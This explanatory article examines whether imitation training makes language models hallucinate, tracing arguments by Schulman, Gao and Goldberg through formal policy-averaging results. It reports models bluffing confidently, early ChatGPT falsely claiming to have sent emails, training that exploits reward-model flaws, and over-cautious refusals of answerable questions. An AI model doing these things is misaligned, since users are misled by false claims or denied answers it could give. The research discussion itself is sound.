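# Does Imitating People Who Know More Teach a Language Model to Hallucinate?

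## What are imitation training, reinforcement learning and hallucination?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are built around these models. They sometimes answer questions with fluent, specific falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant mainly through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy answers that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a score for them. Some researchers think the two methods affect hallucination differently.

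### Learning by copying

Both methods start from a pretrained model. In pretraining, developers run an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives more probability to the word that came next. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" is close enough for most purposes. The pretrained model gives a probability for every possible next word after any stretch of text. To write, the computer draws a word from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

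A pretrained model continues text well but answers questions badly. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that such a model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because both follow questions in ordinary writing.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and pair each one with an answer from a demonstrator. The demonstrator is usually a person, but it can also be a stronger model, in which case the procedure is called distillation. The model then continues training to predict the next word, as before, but now on the demonstrator's answers.

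Suppose the prompt is "When was the Eiffel Tower finished?" and the demonstrator wrote "In 1889". Before fine-tuning, the model gives "In" a probability of 0.8 as the first word and, with "In" in place, gives "1889" a probability of 0.5. The whole answer therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Training works to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is minus the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

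$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the words of the demonstrated answer, and p_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to each word based on the words before it. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes the loss in this form and explains that training on it makes the expert's solution a likely completion of the prompt, token by token. In the Eiffel Tower example, the loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.92. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21. If the model had initially given "1889" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been 4.83, nearly all of it from the date, because words to which the model gives a low probability add the most to the loss.

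This formula uses only the prompt and the demonstrator's words. It gives no credit for a different answer that is just as good ("It was completed in 1889"), and it has no term for whether the demonstrated answer is true.

Researchers also call imitation training behavior cloning, a name from robotics and control. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars and helicopter flight. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the general setting, in which a learner trains on recordings of an expert at work to predict each action from what the expert observed. The learner never sees a reward, and the theory doesn't require the expert to be any good. With a language model, the observation is the prompt plus the words so far, and the action is the next word.

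Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, treat behavior cloning and supervised fine-tuning as synonyms, writing "behavior cloning (i.e., supervised fine-tuning)". Their system, built at OpenAI, answers questions with the help of a web browser, so what it copied from about 6,000 human demonstrations included ordinary actions such as searching, following links and quoting passages. Later papers describe the link slightly differently. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, call the two equivalent, while Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, call them "closely related". Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also point out that the loss reaches its minimum when the model gives every answer the same probability that the demonstrator would. If demonstrators answer a prompt one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the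 time, a model that copied them perfectly would do the same.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning the developers supply prompts without answers. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The aim is to maximize the average score

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

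where y is now an answer drawn from the model itself and r(x, y) is its score.

Jiang and colleagues compare the two training rules, which are similar. Supervised fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction that makes the demonstrator's answer more probable. Reinforcement learning does the same for the model's own answer, but multiplies the step by the answer's score, so a negative score reverses it. If the model writes "In 1887" and receives −1, that answer becomes less probable, but the score doesn't indicate which date would have been right.

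The score gives the model little information to learn from. Goldberg notes that it comes only once, after the last word, and doesn't show which part of the answer raised or lowered it (the "credit assignment" problem). Language tasks also tend to lack an automatic scorer, so people have to judge the answers one by one, which takes time and money.

The usual way around that cost is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a second network,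 the reward model, to score any answer with a single number. The gap between two scores represents the odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, with a gap of 1 corresponding to a probability of about 73%. In the last stage, the model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the model to raise the scores. The team added a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version, because the model will otherwise drift toward answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

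An RLHF model from this pipeline has also been trained by imitation, so comparing it with a "supervised" model means comparing imitation plus reinforcement learning with imitation alone. The score reflects what the contractors preferred, which can include truth if they notice it and care about it. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Goldberg counts any training method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, and notes that many researchers define it more narrowly. The broad definition is convenient for questions about hallucination, as long as the score is used to change the model. Nakano and colleagues also tried a method that uses the score only to select answers. They drew up to 64 answers from the imitation-trained model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred this answer to a single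 answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Picking the best of many samples can improve the answer a user sees, but it doesn't change the model's parameters or any habits stored in them.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination here means a false statement of fact presented as though it were known. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three tries it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". His birthday is in the autumn, so all three answers were wrong, and none carried any sign of doubt.

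A model abstains when it says "I don't know" or declines to answer, and an abstention isn't a hallucination. Nor is a wrong guess with a hedge, such as "possibly in March, but I'm not sure". A lucky guess doesn't count either, because it is true, even if the model arrived at it the same way it arrives at false ones, so a count of hallucinations will miss some of the guessing. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that it can reliably produce it. An unknown fact is one that the model could not reliably produce before fine-tuning.

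Other authors use "hallucination" more widely, which can make their numbers misleading. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) separates closed-domain hallucinations, where the model adds things that aren't in a text it is supposed to stick to, from open-domain ones, where it confidently states something false about the world. Only the open-domain kind fits the definition above. Ouyang and colleagues report the best-known early figures, but these are for closed-domain tasks such as summarizing, where InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. We can learn little from them about how often either model gets a fact such as a birthday wrong.

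A model can also make confident errors when it isn't missing any facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the prompt contains everything needed to answer correctly. They attribute this to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because it handles text in chunks of several letters. They note that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

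Goldberg sorts requests to a language model into three kinds. In a text-grounded request, the user supplies a text and asks for something based on it, like a summary or a translation. In a knowledge-seeking request, the user asks for a true answer from what the model has stored ("What are common causes of flu"). In a creative request, the user asks for a story or a poem. The dispute about imitation is about knowledge-seeking requests, because in a text-grounded task the demonstrator and the model have the same text, and in a creative task the model is supposed to invent.

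Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers were sending at the time. Open question answering made up 12.4%, questions about a supplied text 2.6%, summarization 4.2%, and "generation" (writing something to order) 45.6%. The 12.4% surely undercounts knowledge-seeking requests, because a request for a short biography or an essay on the French Revolution is also "generation" and depends on dozens of remembered facts. A system with a search tool, like WebGPT, makes such requests largely text-grounded, because it first fetches pages and then writes from the passages it has quoted.

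### Probability and how sure a sentence sounds

A language model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a co-author of the WebGPT and InstructGPT papers, explained on the podcast Talk RL in 2022 that a calibrated model should be right in 80% of the cases where it puts 80% on something. If it gets only 60 out of 100 such questions right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions by grouping the answer options by the probability the model gave them and comparing that probability with how often the options in each group were correct.

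A calibrated model can still give wrong answers. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and assigns a probability of 1/365 to each of 365 dates. Its calibration is perfect, because each date would be correct about once in 365 times. But if the model has to give a date, it will almost certainly be wrong.

The measurement is harder with free text because the model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "1889", "In 1889" and "It was finished in 1889". *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem as semantic equivalence. One remedy is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree in meaning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines a model's internal confidence by this kind of agreement, so confidence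 in "1889" is high if repeated answers don't contradict it.

None of this has to show in an answer's wording. Verbal confidence is how sure an answer sounds. The same paper measures it as the probability that a reader would give to a statement, judging only by its language. "The tower was finished in 1889" scores higher than "I think it was around 1889". The birthday model above could give its answer a probability of 1/365 and still print "15-06", just as it would for a date it always gets right.

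In current models, the confidence expressed in the wording is only loosely connected to the model's internal confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* scores the match between them on a scale where 0.5 means they are unrelated, and puts the best models at 0.5 to 0.7. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompting a model to reflect its internal probabilities does not by itself make its wording follow them. On multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that internal probabilities were the best calibrated of the measures it compared, but ordinary users can't see them and have to rely on the wording.

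## What does the argument claim, and who made it?

A language model may sound surer than it is partly because it has copied people who had good reason to sound sure. John Schulman made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023 (Schulman, 2023). Schulman earned his doctorate at Berkeley, and Manke, who interviewed him during the visit, describes him as the leader of the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. His slides were titled "RL and Truthfulness: Towards TruthGPT". TruthGPT was also the name of an "honest" language model that Elon Musk's company X.AI was planning at the time.

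Schulman spent about seven minutes of the hour on how imitation causes hallucination, then roughly ten on uncertainty and when a model should hedge. These estimates are based on the chapter list for the recording on the channel of UC Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department (EECS), where "Conceptual Model" begins at 8:47, "Behavior Cloning" at 11:24 and "Does the model know" at 15:37.

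### A store of facts with a habit on top

According to a detailed summary by The Decoder, an AI news site, Schulman began the talk by dividing hallucinations into two types. In the first, the model guesses wrong. In the second, it is completing a pattern, so it doesn't express uncertainty, doesn't question a false premise in the prompt, or continues a mistake it made earlier. OpenAI (2022) gave an example of a false premise when it launched ChatGPT. Asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, the older InstructGPT wrote that he "was very excited to be here", while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506.

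To explain where the guessing comes from, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a knowledge graph, which is a collection of facts stored as links between things. For example, a link labeled "genre" connects "Star Wars" to "science fiction". In his analogy, pretraining builds the graph, and fine-tuning teaches the model a fairly simple function that looks things up in the graph and puts the result into words.

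Suppose the fine-tuning data contains the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has that fact from pretraining, so it learns only the behavior of looking up the answer and giving it.

In Schulman's second example, the question is the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo, and the demonstrator answers "Solo". If the film never appeared in the model's pretraining text, training still pushes the model to produce a name. According to Schulman, this teaches the model to answer when it lacks the information, even though the demonstrator's answer is correct. A model whose pretraining text covered the film could be trained on the same example without learning to do this.

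Suppose the fine-tuning data has 100 factual questions, and the model knows the answers to 60. The demonstrator knows all 100 answers and gives each in the same plain, confident style. Even if the model can tell which answers it knows, this doesn't help it predict the demonstrator's tone. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for paying attention to its own uncertainty, and it pushes the model to answer the 40 questions whose answers it doesn't know.

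The model may also know something the demonstrator doesn't. The Decoder's summary attributes the resulting error to training on "incorrect answers", but Goldberg describes it more clearly. When the demonstrator writes "I don't know", the model learns to withhold an answer it knows. In the example above, the demonstrator might not know the answers to ten of the 60 questions the model could have answered, so ten examples would train the model to withhold what it knows.

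Ideally, then, the demonstrations would match what the model knows, but the people who write them usually don't know what that is. Schulman thought small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would have the same problem, since ChatGPT also knows things they don't.

### What each kind of training contributes

Schulman still saw a use for imitation. He thought models could estimate whether they knew the answer to a question, at least a simple one, so they could in principle express their uncertainty, but they needed to learn how to phrase it. He therefore recommended that supervised fine-tuning include demonstrations in which the assistant expresses doubt, challenges a premise or admits a mistake.

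In Schulman's view, imitation doesn't teach the model when to use phrases like "I'm not sure." A demonstrator who writes this is reporting on their own memory, and the model may remember the same fact well. Schulman left finding the "behavioral boundaries" to reinforcement learning, where the model answers from its own knowledge and gets a score that can depend on whether this particular model was right.

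Goldberg adds a practical reason for doing the imitation first. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, so a model that never answers "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. A few demonstrations get the model to give that answer sometimes. On their own, though, they may teach a crude rule, such as never answering questions about people, which has little to do with whether the model has the relevant knowledge. Goldberg also warns that either kind of training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" too often.

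Schulman's recipe is clearest for short questions. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, and his extreme example was a single error in 100 lines of code. The Decoder reports other reservations he had, including that the people who judge answers may lack the information to check them, and that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also wanted models to look up and cite sources, as WebGPT does.

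### Six premises and two conclusions

Schulman's argument has two conclusions, and they rest on different premises. The premises are:

1. Demonstrators state facts that the model lacks.
2. Nobody who writes or checks the demonstrations can see which facts those are.
3. Fine-tuning changes the model's habit of answering more than it changes its stock of facts.
4. The habit generalizes to questions outside the training data.
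5. The model has an internal signal of its own uncertainty.
6. A score on the model's own answers can tie the habit of answering to that signal.

The conclusion about the cause, that imitation teaches a model to hallucinate, depends on premises 1, 3 and 4. If demonstrators never went beyond the model's knowledge, the model would get no practice at answering questions it can't answer from what it knows. If fine-tuning mainly added facts, the model would learn about one more film from the Han Solo example. If the habit didn't generalize, it would affect only the questions in the training data, which users will rarely ask word for word.

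Premise 2 explains why developers can't easily avoid the problem. If they could see which 40 of the 100 answers the model didn't know, they could replace them with "I don't know". But the premise is weaker than it looks, because although the person writing an answer can't see what the model knows, a developer can ask the model the question before fine-tuning and check its reply.

The conclusion about the cure is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to answer when it knows and to hedge or abstain when it doesn't. This conclusion depends on premises 5 and 6, and on premise 4 because users will ask questions the model was never scored on. It doesn't depend on premises 1 to 3, because reinforcement learning might also reduce hallucinations that came from pretraining and had nothing to do with demonstrators.

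Even if imitation causes hallucination, reinforcement learning might not fix it. The model might have no usable signal of its uncertainty, or the people scoring its answers might be unable to tell true answers from merely plausible ones. The claim that reinforcement learning is *necessary* is stronger still, because it requires that developers have no practical way around premise 2 and that no form of imitation could fix the problem.

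Schulman had already given his reasons for premise 5 on TalkRL in 2022. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to the next word, so he thought the model must have the information needed to judge longer statements too. He also expected it to keep track of whether a text is true, because that helps predict how the text continues. He was more cautious about facts "on the edge of its knowledge", where he said a model would have a hard time. This limitation matters because that information is most useful for facts the model has only partly learned.

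Readers of Goldberg's post objected to premise 3 almost at once. One recalled that Schulman had talked about "small scale fine-tuning", and took this to mean adjusting only the last layer or layers of the network. The reader wrote that developers commonly adjust all the layers, which could add facts to the store just as pretraining does. Another reader pointed out that training on the Han Solo question makes "Solo" a more likely answer next time, which is the desired result.

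Both readers have a point, but premise 3 doesn't require that the model learn no facts. InstructGPT was fine-tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations. Even if it had memorized a new fact from every one, those would be a tiny fraction of the facts users might ask about, whereas a habit of answering could affect its response to every question. Researchers need experiments to measure how much fine-tuning changes the model's knowledge and its habit of answering.

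### Gao's earlier version

Leo Gao had published much of the argument in December 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI safety. Gao was mainly interested in when a model should ask for information. Suppose the demonstrator has more common sense than the model. A person told to put away the shopping doesn't ask whether ice cream goes in the freezer. A model that copies this person will ask such questions just as rarely, although it may need to ask them more often. When it lacks the information, it has to guess, and it then acts as confidently as a person who knew the answer. Gao's short mathematical explanation for this amounts to the policy averaging result.

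Another of Gao's examples involves no missing information. A person and a model can both use a calculator, with a small penalty for each use. A person who is good at mental arithmetic will seldom use it. A model that copies this habit will get more sums wrong if it is worse at arithmetic than the person, and will use the calculator too often if it is better.

The person and the model have the same numbers but differ in what they can work out from them. Gao's version is therefore broader than Schulman's, which treats knowledge as a store of facts. It could also apply to the letter-counting mistakes described earlier, since a person who can count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" has no reason to sound unsure.

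Gao considered the obvious remedy of putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt. In practice, people rely on too much unstated knowledge for that to work. If they leave something out, Gao wrote, the model "will silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened." Gao also described the reverse error, in which a model that knows more than its demonstrator collects information it doesn't need and then ignores it, so its decision is as poor as the demonstrator's. Gao thought this was less dangerous, though it could lead developers to underestimate the model.

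Gao was more guarded than Schulman would later be about reinforcement learning as a cure. An agent that is consistently overconfident or underconfident earns less reward, so reinforcement learning pushes a model toward calibration, but it also pushes the model to exploit any flaw in the reward. A system that combines imitation with reinforcement learning could therefore have the problems of either, both or neither.

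Gao also saw a problem with the usual penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model, because it penalizes changes that fix the model's overconfidence as strongly as any other change. Gao hoped that researchers could design a penalty that applied lightly to corrections to calibration and heavily to other changes.

Gao and Schulman differ most over pretraining. Gao counted it as behavior cloning on a huge scale, because people who write on the internet also know things the model doesn't. Gao wrote that the problem "definitely happens" in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Schulman treated pretraining as the source of good calibration.

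Schulman and Gao disagree partly because they use the same word differently. Schulman was talking about the probabilities a model gives to the next word, and Gao about whether the model acts as though it had information it lacks. The birthday model described earlier is calibrated in Schulman's sense but does badly by Gao's standard. But if Gao is right about pretraining, supervised fine-tuning can't be the only source of this habit, though it may strengthen it.

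A reply to the post cited related work from October 2021 by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind. They called such errors "delusions" and attributed them to models not understanding the cause and effect of their own actions. Their explanation also concerns imitation, but it doesn't depend on what a particular set of fine-tuning answers contains.

OpenAI included the argument in its November 2022 announcement of ChatGPT, as one of three reasons why it was hard to stop the system from writing plausible falsehoods. The announcement said that supervised training "misleads the model" because the model should answer according to its own knowledge but copies answers that reflect the demonstrator's. Schulman is listed first in the announcement's acknowledgments, and he and Gao had written a paper together that year on what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far.

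OpenAI's other two reasons concern fixing the problem. There was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Both are obstacles to premise 6, and OpenAI published them about five months before the Berkeley talk.

### Goldberg's stronger version

Goldberg's written version of the talk was online by 22 April, three days after Schulman gave it. Goldberg had been wondering why anyone would use reinforcement learning, despite its cost and difficulty, when supervised fine-tuning worked so well. He discusses two other possible reasons before Schulman's.

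One reason is that supervised fine-tuning gives no credit for good answers worded differently from the example. Goldberg found this intuitive but unconvincing, because the method works so well in practice. The other reason comes from learning theory. A demonstrator who shows only correct examples can mislead a learner by leaving out important ones, even through carelessness. A learner who can try an answer and be told it is wrong is much harder to mislead. Goldberg thought this was part of the explanation.

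Goldberg put more weight on Schulman's argument. If the model knows the demonstrated answer, training teaches it to connect questions with what it knows, as intended. If it doesn't, it may memorize that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may learn to make things up in general. Since nobody knows which questions fall into which case, Goldberg concludes that supervised training "teaches the model to lie" and that developers "must" use reinforcement learning for questions that draw on the model's own knowledge. He writes that the two other arguments may or may not hold in practice, but that this one "provably holds".

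That is more than his reasoning supports. He offers no formal proof, and his own account of the unknown case includes both a harmless outcome and a harmful one. Only evidence about how models generalize can show which is more common. A model might, for example, learn to give short, direct answers without learning to ignore its uncertainty. The "must" is an even stronger claim, because it rules out every way of finding out what the model knows and adjusting the demonstrations to match.

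"Lie" is also a strong word for it, because a liar says something he believes is false. The model in the Han Solo example has no belief about the title, so it is closer to a student bluffing in an exam.

Goldberg explains premise 6 in more detail than the reports of the talk do. Early in reinforcement learning, a model may get good scores for a few correct guesses, which encourages guessing. But most made-up answers are wrong, so over many questions guessing gets bad scores. The model should then learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain. This works only if wrong answers reliably score worse than abstentions, and Goldberg admits that such a reward is "not easy to get right".

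One reader of the post objected that in the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the raw models and the versions with reinforcement learning. This is a fair challenge to the claim that RLHF as OpenAI practiced it had already fixed hallucination. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because those figures come from tasks in which the demonstrator and the model were given the same text, so Premise 1 hardly applies.

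### What Schulman and OpenAI said later

Schulman gave another invited talk in 2023, at the machine learning conference ICML. In the abstract of *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), he describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. The abstract doesn't mention hallucination, but the description applies directly to premise 6, because a confident falsehood can get past both the people who judge the answers and the reward model that stands in for them.

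In a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman still held that models have "some calibration regarding what they know", and said this was why they don't hallucinate worse than they do. He was less insistent on reinforcement learning. Patel asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because people may write excellent answers that the model couldn't have produced itself. But he thought several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come "pretty close".

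This keeps the explanation from Berkeley but relaxes the remedy. Editing starts from text the model wrote, so the training answers should stay closer to its knowledge. Schulman did say that such a procedure looks "a bit more like RL". An editor who corrects a wrong date can also still insert a fact that the model lacks.

He also told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails or to be able to call an Uber. His team added about 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things, and the model then behaved sensibly about many other abilities that the examples hadn't covered. This supports premise 4, since a habit spread widely from very little data. It is less informative about factual questions. The assistant could never send an email, but it knows some films and not others, and no fixed set of answers can teach it which ones it knows.

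OpenAI researchers have since put forward a different main explanation, which Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, summarized in a talk. They argue that pretrained models are calibrated but can't always tell fact from fiction, and that later training penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, so a model does better by guessing. Neither step involves a demonstrator who knows more than the model. On this account, a model could learn to bluff even if it already knew every answer it copied.

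## Why would imitating someone who knows more produce confident guesses?

Unlike Kalai's explanation, Schulman and Gao's requires a demonstrator who knows more than the model. A few lines of mathematics show what an ideal learner learns from such a demonstrator.

A model might be trained to answer questions about the birth towns of little-known Portuguese painters by imitating a demonstrator who has looked up every painter. The model has only clues, such as a surname and a style of painting. Among painters with a given set of clues, 50% come from Porto, 30% from Braga and 20% from Faro, so the model can do no better than to assign the towns those probabilities. The demonstrator always names the right town in a plain sentence, and the model is trained to predict that sentence.

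The model's best prediction is a 50% probability for "Porto", 30% for "Braga" and 20% for "Faro". It gives "I don't know" a probability of zero because the demonstrator never wrote it. When the model answers questions, it always names a town and sounds like someone who has looked up the answer.

### Policy averaging

To state this generally, let x be everything the learner has to go on, meaning the question plus whatever it remembers. Let z be the fact that only the demonstrator has. The demonstrator gives answer y with probability π(y | x, z), and the learner gives it with probability q(y | x). Over many demonstrations, the learner's average loss is

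$$L(q) = -\sum_z P(z \mid x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\, \log q(y \mid x)$$

The learner can't see z, so the term log q(y | x) is the same for every value of z. That lets us add up everything else first:

$$\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

This is the demonstrator's average behavior over everything the learner can't see. The loss then becomes

$$L(q) = -\sum_y \bar\pi(y \mid x)\, \log q(y \mid x) = H(\bar\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, q)$$

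H, the entropy of the average, measures how spread out the average is, and the learner can't change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the average. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match (Gibbs' inequality). The loss is therefore lowest when q equals the average.

This result is called policy averaging, a name from robotics, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove it as Proposition 1 of *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, using the same two steps. Their teachers are programs that see a whole map, and their students see only part of it. They call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

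In a footnote, Gao explains that drawing an answer from this average gives the same result as first drawing a value of z from the learner's beliefs and then acting as the demonstrator would if that value were true. In the painter example, the model in effect draws a town at random, with Porto the most likely, and then writes what someone sure of that town would write. The randomness affects only the choice of town, so the answer keeps the confident tone of a demonstrator who had no doubts.

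More training of the same kind can't fix this. In the painter example, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which is about 1.03. A more honest learner that kept half of its probability for "I don't know" and divided the rest among the towns in the same proportions would have a loss of 1.72, so training would push it away from saying "I don't know". *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits the loss of a learner with a better-informed teacher into a fitting error that training can remove and a residual that it can't. The paper also proves that the learner can't shrink the residual by writing more text before it answers, because that text comes from the same limited information. The learner has to get new information, for example by zooming in on a picture or looking up the painter's birth town.

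The problem disappears if the learner sees everything the expert bases decisions on. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) prove in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that copying the expert's behavior then reproduces the expert's performance. They contrast this with a program that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway, which doesn't show the brake lights of the car in front that human drivers react to. In a toy version of the problem, the expert always earns a reward of 1, while a learner that perfectly matches how often the expert takes each action earns 0.5 on average.

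The demonstrator can also know more than the model without doing harm. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, point out that the gap is zero if the demonstrator's extra information doesn't change what the demonstrator does, given what the model sees. For example, a demonstrator who knows the birth town of every Portuguese painter can safely show a model how to name the capital of Portugal, because knowing the birth towns doesn't affect the answer.

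### Calibrated probabilities and overconfident sentences

If the trained model draws its answer at random from its probabilities, it draws the true town with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so it is wrong 62% of the time. If developers set it to give its most likely answer, it always outputs "Porto" and is wrong 50% of the time.

Its probabilities are still perfectly calibrated, like the birthday model's. It gives Faro a probability of 0.2, and 20% of these painters come from Faro. But its verbal confidence is too high, because "He was born in Faro" sounds certain.

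A demonstrator who sometimes admits ignorance would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the demonstrator works from memory and answers "I don't know" to 20% of the questions about painters, and that what they have forgotten is unrelated to what the model knows. The probability of an abstention is then 0.2 for every value of z, so the average is also 0.2. The model learns to abstain on 20% of these questions, both when it is guessing among three towns and when it is certain.

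| Model's knowledge | Demonstrator | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Always answers | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Unsure (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Abstains on 20% | 30.4% | 49.6% | 20% |
| Certain | Abstains on 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The unsure model gives fewer wrong answers than before, but only because it gives fewer answers. When it names a town, it is still wrong 62% of the time. The certain model withholds one correct answer in five. Similarly, if the demonstrator writes "I think" in 10% of answers, for reasons the model has no access to, the model will write it in 10% of its own.

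Real demonstrators are likely to do somewhat better than this, because what people forget isn't random. They will abstain more often on obscure painters than on famous ones, and the model can usually distinguish the two, so it can learn to do the same. This will often be right, since obscure painters also appear less in its pretraining text. But the model is still copying the demonstrator's pattern of abstaining, which helps only as far as their gaps in knowledge overlap.

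Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied self-distillation in models that had to end each answer with a number for their confidence. In self-distillation, the same model acts as a teacher, which is given extra material such as a worked solution, and as a student, which is given only the question. The extra material justifies the teacher's confidence being near 1, and the student learns to state similar confidence. After this training, the average confidence that the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B stated on science questions rose from 0.90 to 0.97.

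However, the model was already badly overconfident before distillation, and its overconfidence then fell from 59 percentage points to 48 because its accuracy rose more than its confidence did, from 31% to 49%. Clearer evidence comes from a variant in which the researchers replaced the confidence number in the training answers with the student's own success rate. The model's average stated confidence dropped to 38%, which was about 12 points too low. So its stated confidence depended heavily on the number in the answers it copied, as policy averaging would predict.

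### What the demonstrator never does

Weihs and colleagues use a game called Poisoned Doors to show how badly an imitator can do, even when it imitates a perfect expert. The player chooses among four doors. The first has a combination lock, and entering the right code earns 1 point. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each game, earns 2 points, and opening either of the others loses 2.

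The expert knows which door earns 2 points and always opens it. The imitator sees the expert open the second, third and fourth doors equally often and never the first, so it learns to pick one of those three at random, for an expected score of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3. Someone who knows the code but not the winning door should always open the first door for 1 point. With N doors, the imitator's expected score is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows.

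Abstaining is like the locked door. It scores lower than a correct answer, so a demonstrator who knows the answer has no reason to abstain, but it may be the best choice for a model that would otherwise guess. The model can't learn this by imitation, because the loss depends only on how often the demonstrator took each action.

Developers also can't get around this by weighting some demonstrations more heavily than others. Dai and colleagues prove that, whatever the weights, a learner that minimizes the loss never takes an action that the teacher never takes. If the teacher takes an action at most 1% of the time, so does that learner.

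The missing action may be one that would have given the learner the information it needs. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle with two doors. Opening one reveals gold and earns 10 points, while opening the other reveals a tiger and loses 100. The player can first listen at the doors, which loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, reveals for certain where the tiger is. An expert who already knows never listens, so an imitator opens a door at random and averages −45 points. A player who listens first gets 9 (leaving aside a small discount for delay). For a chat assistant, the equivalent of listening could be running a search or asking the user a question, as in Gao's example of putting away the shopping.

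Adding reinforcement learning afterward doesn't always help. In Poisoned Doors, a player trained by imitation has learned to avoid the locked door. It can discover that the door is worth a point only by trying it and guessing the whole code correctly. Weihs and colleagues used a code of ten symbols with three options for each, which allows 59,049 combinations. Imitation alone scored −0.59, and imitation combined with reinforcement learning scored −0.17. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, which is the reward for a wrong code. Their own method scored the full 1 point. It copies the expert only where the player could in principle reproduce the expert's choice, and learns from rewards elsewhere.

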